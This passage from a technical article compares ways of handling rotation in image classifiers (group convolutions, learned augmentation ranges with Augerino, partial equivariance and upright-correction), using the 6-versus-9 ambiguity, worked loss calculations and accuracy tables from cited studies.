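Confusion between 4 and 7 may not explain the whole jump either. In the 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues, which used a network invariant to quarter turns and flips, these two digits accounted for only about a fifth of the accuracy lost on handwriting.

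### Dropping the symmetry in later layers

Strokes and edges run in every direction even in upright digits, so a symmetry that makes whole digits harder to recognize can still help the network detect their parts. Weiler and Cesa therefore kept the symmetry in the early layers and dropped it in the later ones, where the network could then use different weights for different orientations.

Dropping the symmetry just before the last convolution reduced the error from 0.95 to 0.75 percent for the network with 16 rotations, and from 1.68 to 0.68 percent for the network that also had flips. Both errors are lower than the 0.82 percent of the same design without either symmetry. Dropping the symmetry after the first layer reduced the error to about 0.8 percent, and keeping it for more layers generally lowered the error further.

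The improved network no longer guarantees the same answer for a rotated digit. If a task requires that guarantee, the developer can drop only the harmful part of the symmetry. On randomly rotated MNIST, Weiler and Cesa started with rotations and flips, then dropped only the flips. The error was 0.78 percent, compared with 1.65 percent when they kept both throughout.

On CIFAR-10's photographs, which are mostly upright, building symmetry into a standard network lowered its error from 3.87 percent to as little as 2.91 percent. The best version preserved symmetry under quarter turns and flips through the end of the network. Invariance is less risky here than with digits, because rotating a picture of a frog does not make it look like another class, such as a ship.

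### Learning how far to rotate

A developer may not know how much rotation a task allows. Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, introduced Augerino, a method that learns the range during training. For rotations, it works in three steps:

1. Draw a random number ε between −1 and 1, and turn the training image by ε × θ, where θ is the current limit.
2. Calculate the classification loss on the turned copy, using the original label.
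3. Adjust both the network's weights and θ to reduce

L = classification loss − λθ².

The second term rewards a wide range. Without it, training would not increase θ, because widening the range doesn't improve the fit of a network that already fits the training images at a narrow range. At test time, the classifier averages its predictions over several random rotations of the image.

Benton and colleagues use the 6 and the 9 to explain why θ stops growing. Widening the range of rotations doesn't raise the classification loss as long as every turned 6 still looks like a 6. Once some copies look like 9s but are still labeled 6, the loss rises and should outweigh the reward for a wider range.

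A rough calculation shows that this depends on λ. It assumes that the digits start upright, that all ten are equally common, and that every 9 is a 6 turned by exactly 180 degrees. Up to θ = 90 degrees, no turned 6 matches a turned 9. When θ is 100 degrees, a 6 turned by between 80 and 100 degrees matches a 9 turned the other way, so a fifth of the copies of these two digits are ambiguous. The best possible loss on an ambiguous copy is ln 2, or 0.693. Widening the range from 90 to 100 degrees therefore adds 0.2 × 0.693 = 0.139 to the loss on 6s and 9s, or 0.028 to the average over all ten digits.

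With angles in radians, the reward for the same change is λ × (1.745² − 1.571²) = 0.58λ. At λ = 0.01 this is 0.006, so the range stops at 90 degrees. At λ = 0.1 it is 0.058, twice the increase in loss, and θ would keep growing to a full turn. The extra loss on the 6s and 9s is too small to prevent this because it is averaged with the loss on the other eight digits. Benton and colleagues used values of λ from 0.01 to 0.1 and found the choice made little difference, but their tests did not include this case.

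Augerino's main test of a limited range used two video-game characters, Mario and Iggy. Each was upright or upside down and tilted by up to 45 degrees, and the four combinations of character and orientation were the classes. The correct range of extra rotation is 45 degrees, because turning the most tilted pictures further than that would bring them closer to the other orientation. Augerino found approximately this range whether it started too wide or too narrow. *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022) repeated the experiment with the same result. The test is easier than digits in one respect, because all four classes have the same rotation limit.

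*Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) reports that Augerino had difficulty with partially rotated MNIST digits and that the range it learned depended on λ and on how the program expressed the range. When the program used the inverse of the usual parameter, a larger number meant a smaller range, so the reward favored smaller ranges instead of larger ones.

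### Partial equivariance

Romero and Lohit let each layer learn its own range of angles. A full group convolution computes a filter's response at every angle, while a partial one computes it only at angles within the learned range.

Suppose the range is 90 degrees either way and a filter responds most strongly to an upright 6 at 0 degrees. If the image is turned by 60 degrees, the strongest response moves to 60 degrees, which is within the range. If the image is turned by 180 degrees, the strongest response moves to 180 degrees, which is outside the range, so the layer does not record it. The next layer therefore receives different numbers and can give a different answer.

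In their test with 6s at all angles, the partial network learned where the label changes from 6 to 9 without any added reward for wide ranges, while networks with full rotation symmetry could do no better than chance. The partial network also learned to distinguish mirrored 6s from normal ones with perfect accuracy, while a network invariant to flips scored 50 percent.

Photographs are a more realistic test. On CIFAR-10, Romero and Lohit measured these accuracies:

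| Network | Ordinary | Full rotation symmetry | Augerino | Partial symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 8 rotations | 83.1% | 86.1% | 82.4% | 88.6% |
| 13 layers, 4 rotations | 91.2% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.3% |

Partial symmetry is best in both rows, but in the larger network it beats the ordinary version by only about a point. Full rotation symmetry lowered the larger network's accuracy, although Weiler and Cesa's best network on the same dataset kept quarter-turn symmetry through its last layer. How much full symmetry lowers accuracy on photographs therefore seems to depend on the network's design as well as on the images.

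Flips are harder to learn than ranges of angles. A flip is either applied or not, with no amount to adjust, so the network has to learn the probability of applying it. Romero and Lohit found these probabilities unstable to train, so they used a learning rate ten times lower for them.

Each layer in this method still has one range for all images, even though a 0 can be rotated by any angle without becoming another digit and a 6 cannot. *Variational Partial Group Convolutions for Input-Aware Partial Equivariance of Rotations and Color-Shifts* lets the range vary with the image. Its model learned different ranges for different kinds of image, but on CIFAR-10 it was about as accurate as the method with one range per layer. The paper's explanation is that CIFAR-10 images do not differ enough in how much rotation they tolerate.

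### Turning the image upright first

A program can also correct the image instead of changing the classifier. It tries several rotations, scores how upright each result looks and passes the best one to the classifier. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) uses large pretrained models for the scoring and needs no further training. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, with photographs turned to one of eight angles, the method was 0.4 to 2.1 percent more accurate than methods trained for each dataset. Its accuracy was within 0.9 to 2.1 percent of that of a system given the correct angle.

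A poor score can do more harm than the rotation itself. Li, Armstrong and Xu (2026), in *Rotation-Robust Regression with Convolutional Model Trees*, tested a classifier made of decision trees on MNIST. Their program tried five rotations between −40 and 40 degrees and chose the one that gave the classifier the most confidence. For one version of the classifier, the results were:

| Rotation of the test digits | Without correction | With correction |
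|---|---|---|
| 0° | 92.4% | 60.1% |
| 20° | 77.3% | 58.6% |
| 40° | 37.3% | 55.5% |
| 60° | 17.6% | 39.6% |

The correction helps at 40 and 60 degrees, but it turns many upright digits out of position because the most confident answer often comes from a wrong angle. Li and colleagues suggest favouring 0 degrees, or turning an image only when that raises confidence by more than a set amount. These trees are much less accurate than modern networks on upright digits, so the size of the loss may be different for modern networks.

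Even a perfect measure of uprightness cannot tell a 6 from a 9 if the two digits have the same shape. The program can turn either one into an upright 6 or an upright 9, and the results look equally upright. A system that allows every correction gives a 6 and a half-turned 6 the same answer, so it has the same minimum error as a network with built-in invariance. Limiting the correction to 40 degrees either way avoids the confusion, but only if the original tilt was small. A program that also undoes flips has the same problem with the 2 and 5 on a digital display.

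The missing information has to come from the rest of the page. *Seeing Straight* (2025) finds the orientation of a whole document page before a second program reads the text. Its method chooses among 12 angles, 30 degrees apart, using close-up sections and a reduced view of the full page. A page tilted halfway between two of these angles would still be 15 degrees off after correction, so the second program still has to tolerate some tilt.

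When no such context exists, the system should be able to report that the orientation is unknown. *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, includes "cannot be determined" among the answers. In one of its examples, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a definite orientation even though the ambiguity appeared in its written reasoning.

### Choosing a method for the task

Augmentation is the simplest choice for characters that arrive upright apart from small tilts and bends. The developer should distort each class only as far as human readers can still recognize it, and either leave out flips or correct the labels of the flipped copies. If training images are scarce, group convolutions in the early layers can also help, with the symmetry dropped before the last layer.

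Images that have no right way up, such as slices of tissue, suit group convolutions that preserve invariance through the final layer. Augmentation can approximate this invariance but does not guarantee it. For everyday photographs, horizontal flips are usually safe. The evidence on large rotations is mixed, so developers should compare full, partial and no rotation symmetry on the actual task.

Partial equivariance is the best fit for a classifier that has to read characters at any angle and name them as they appear. The training set must include rotated characters labeled as readers would label them, because no method can learn that an upside-down 6 is a 9 if every rotated copy is labeled 6. Augerino suits tasks where all classes tolerate about the same rotation, and the developer should check that the learned range stays similar when λ changes.

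To recover what the writer wrote on a page scanned at an unknown angle, the program should turn the whole page upright before reading individual characters. For an isolated 6 or 9 of unknown orientation, the classifier should report both readings.
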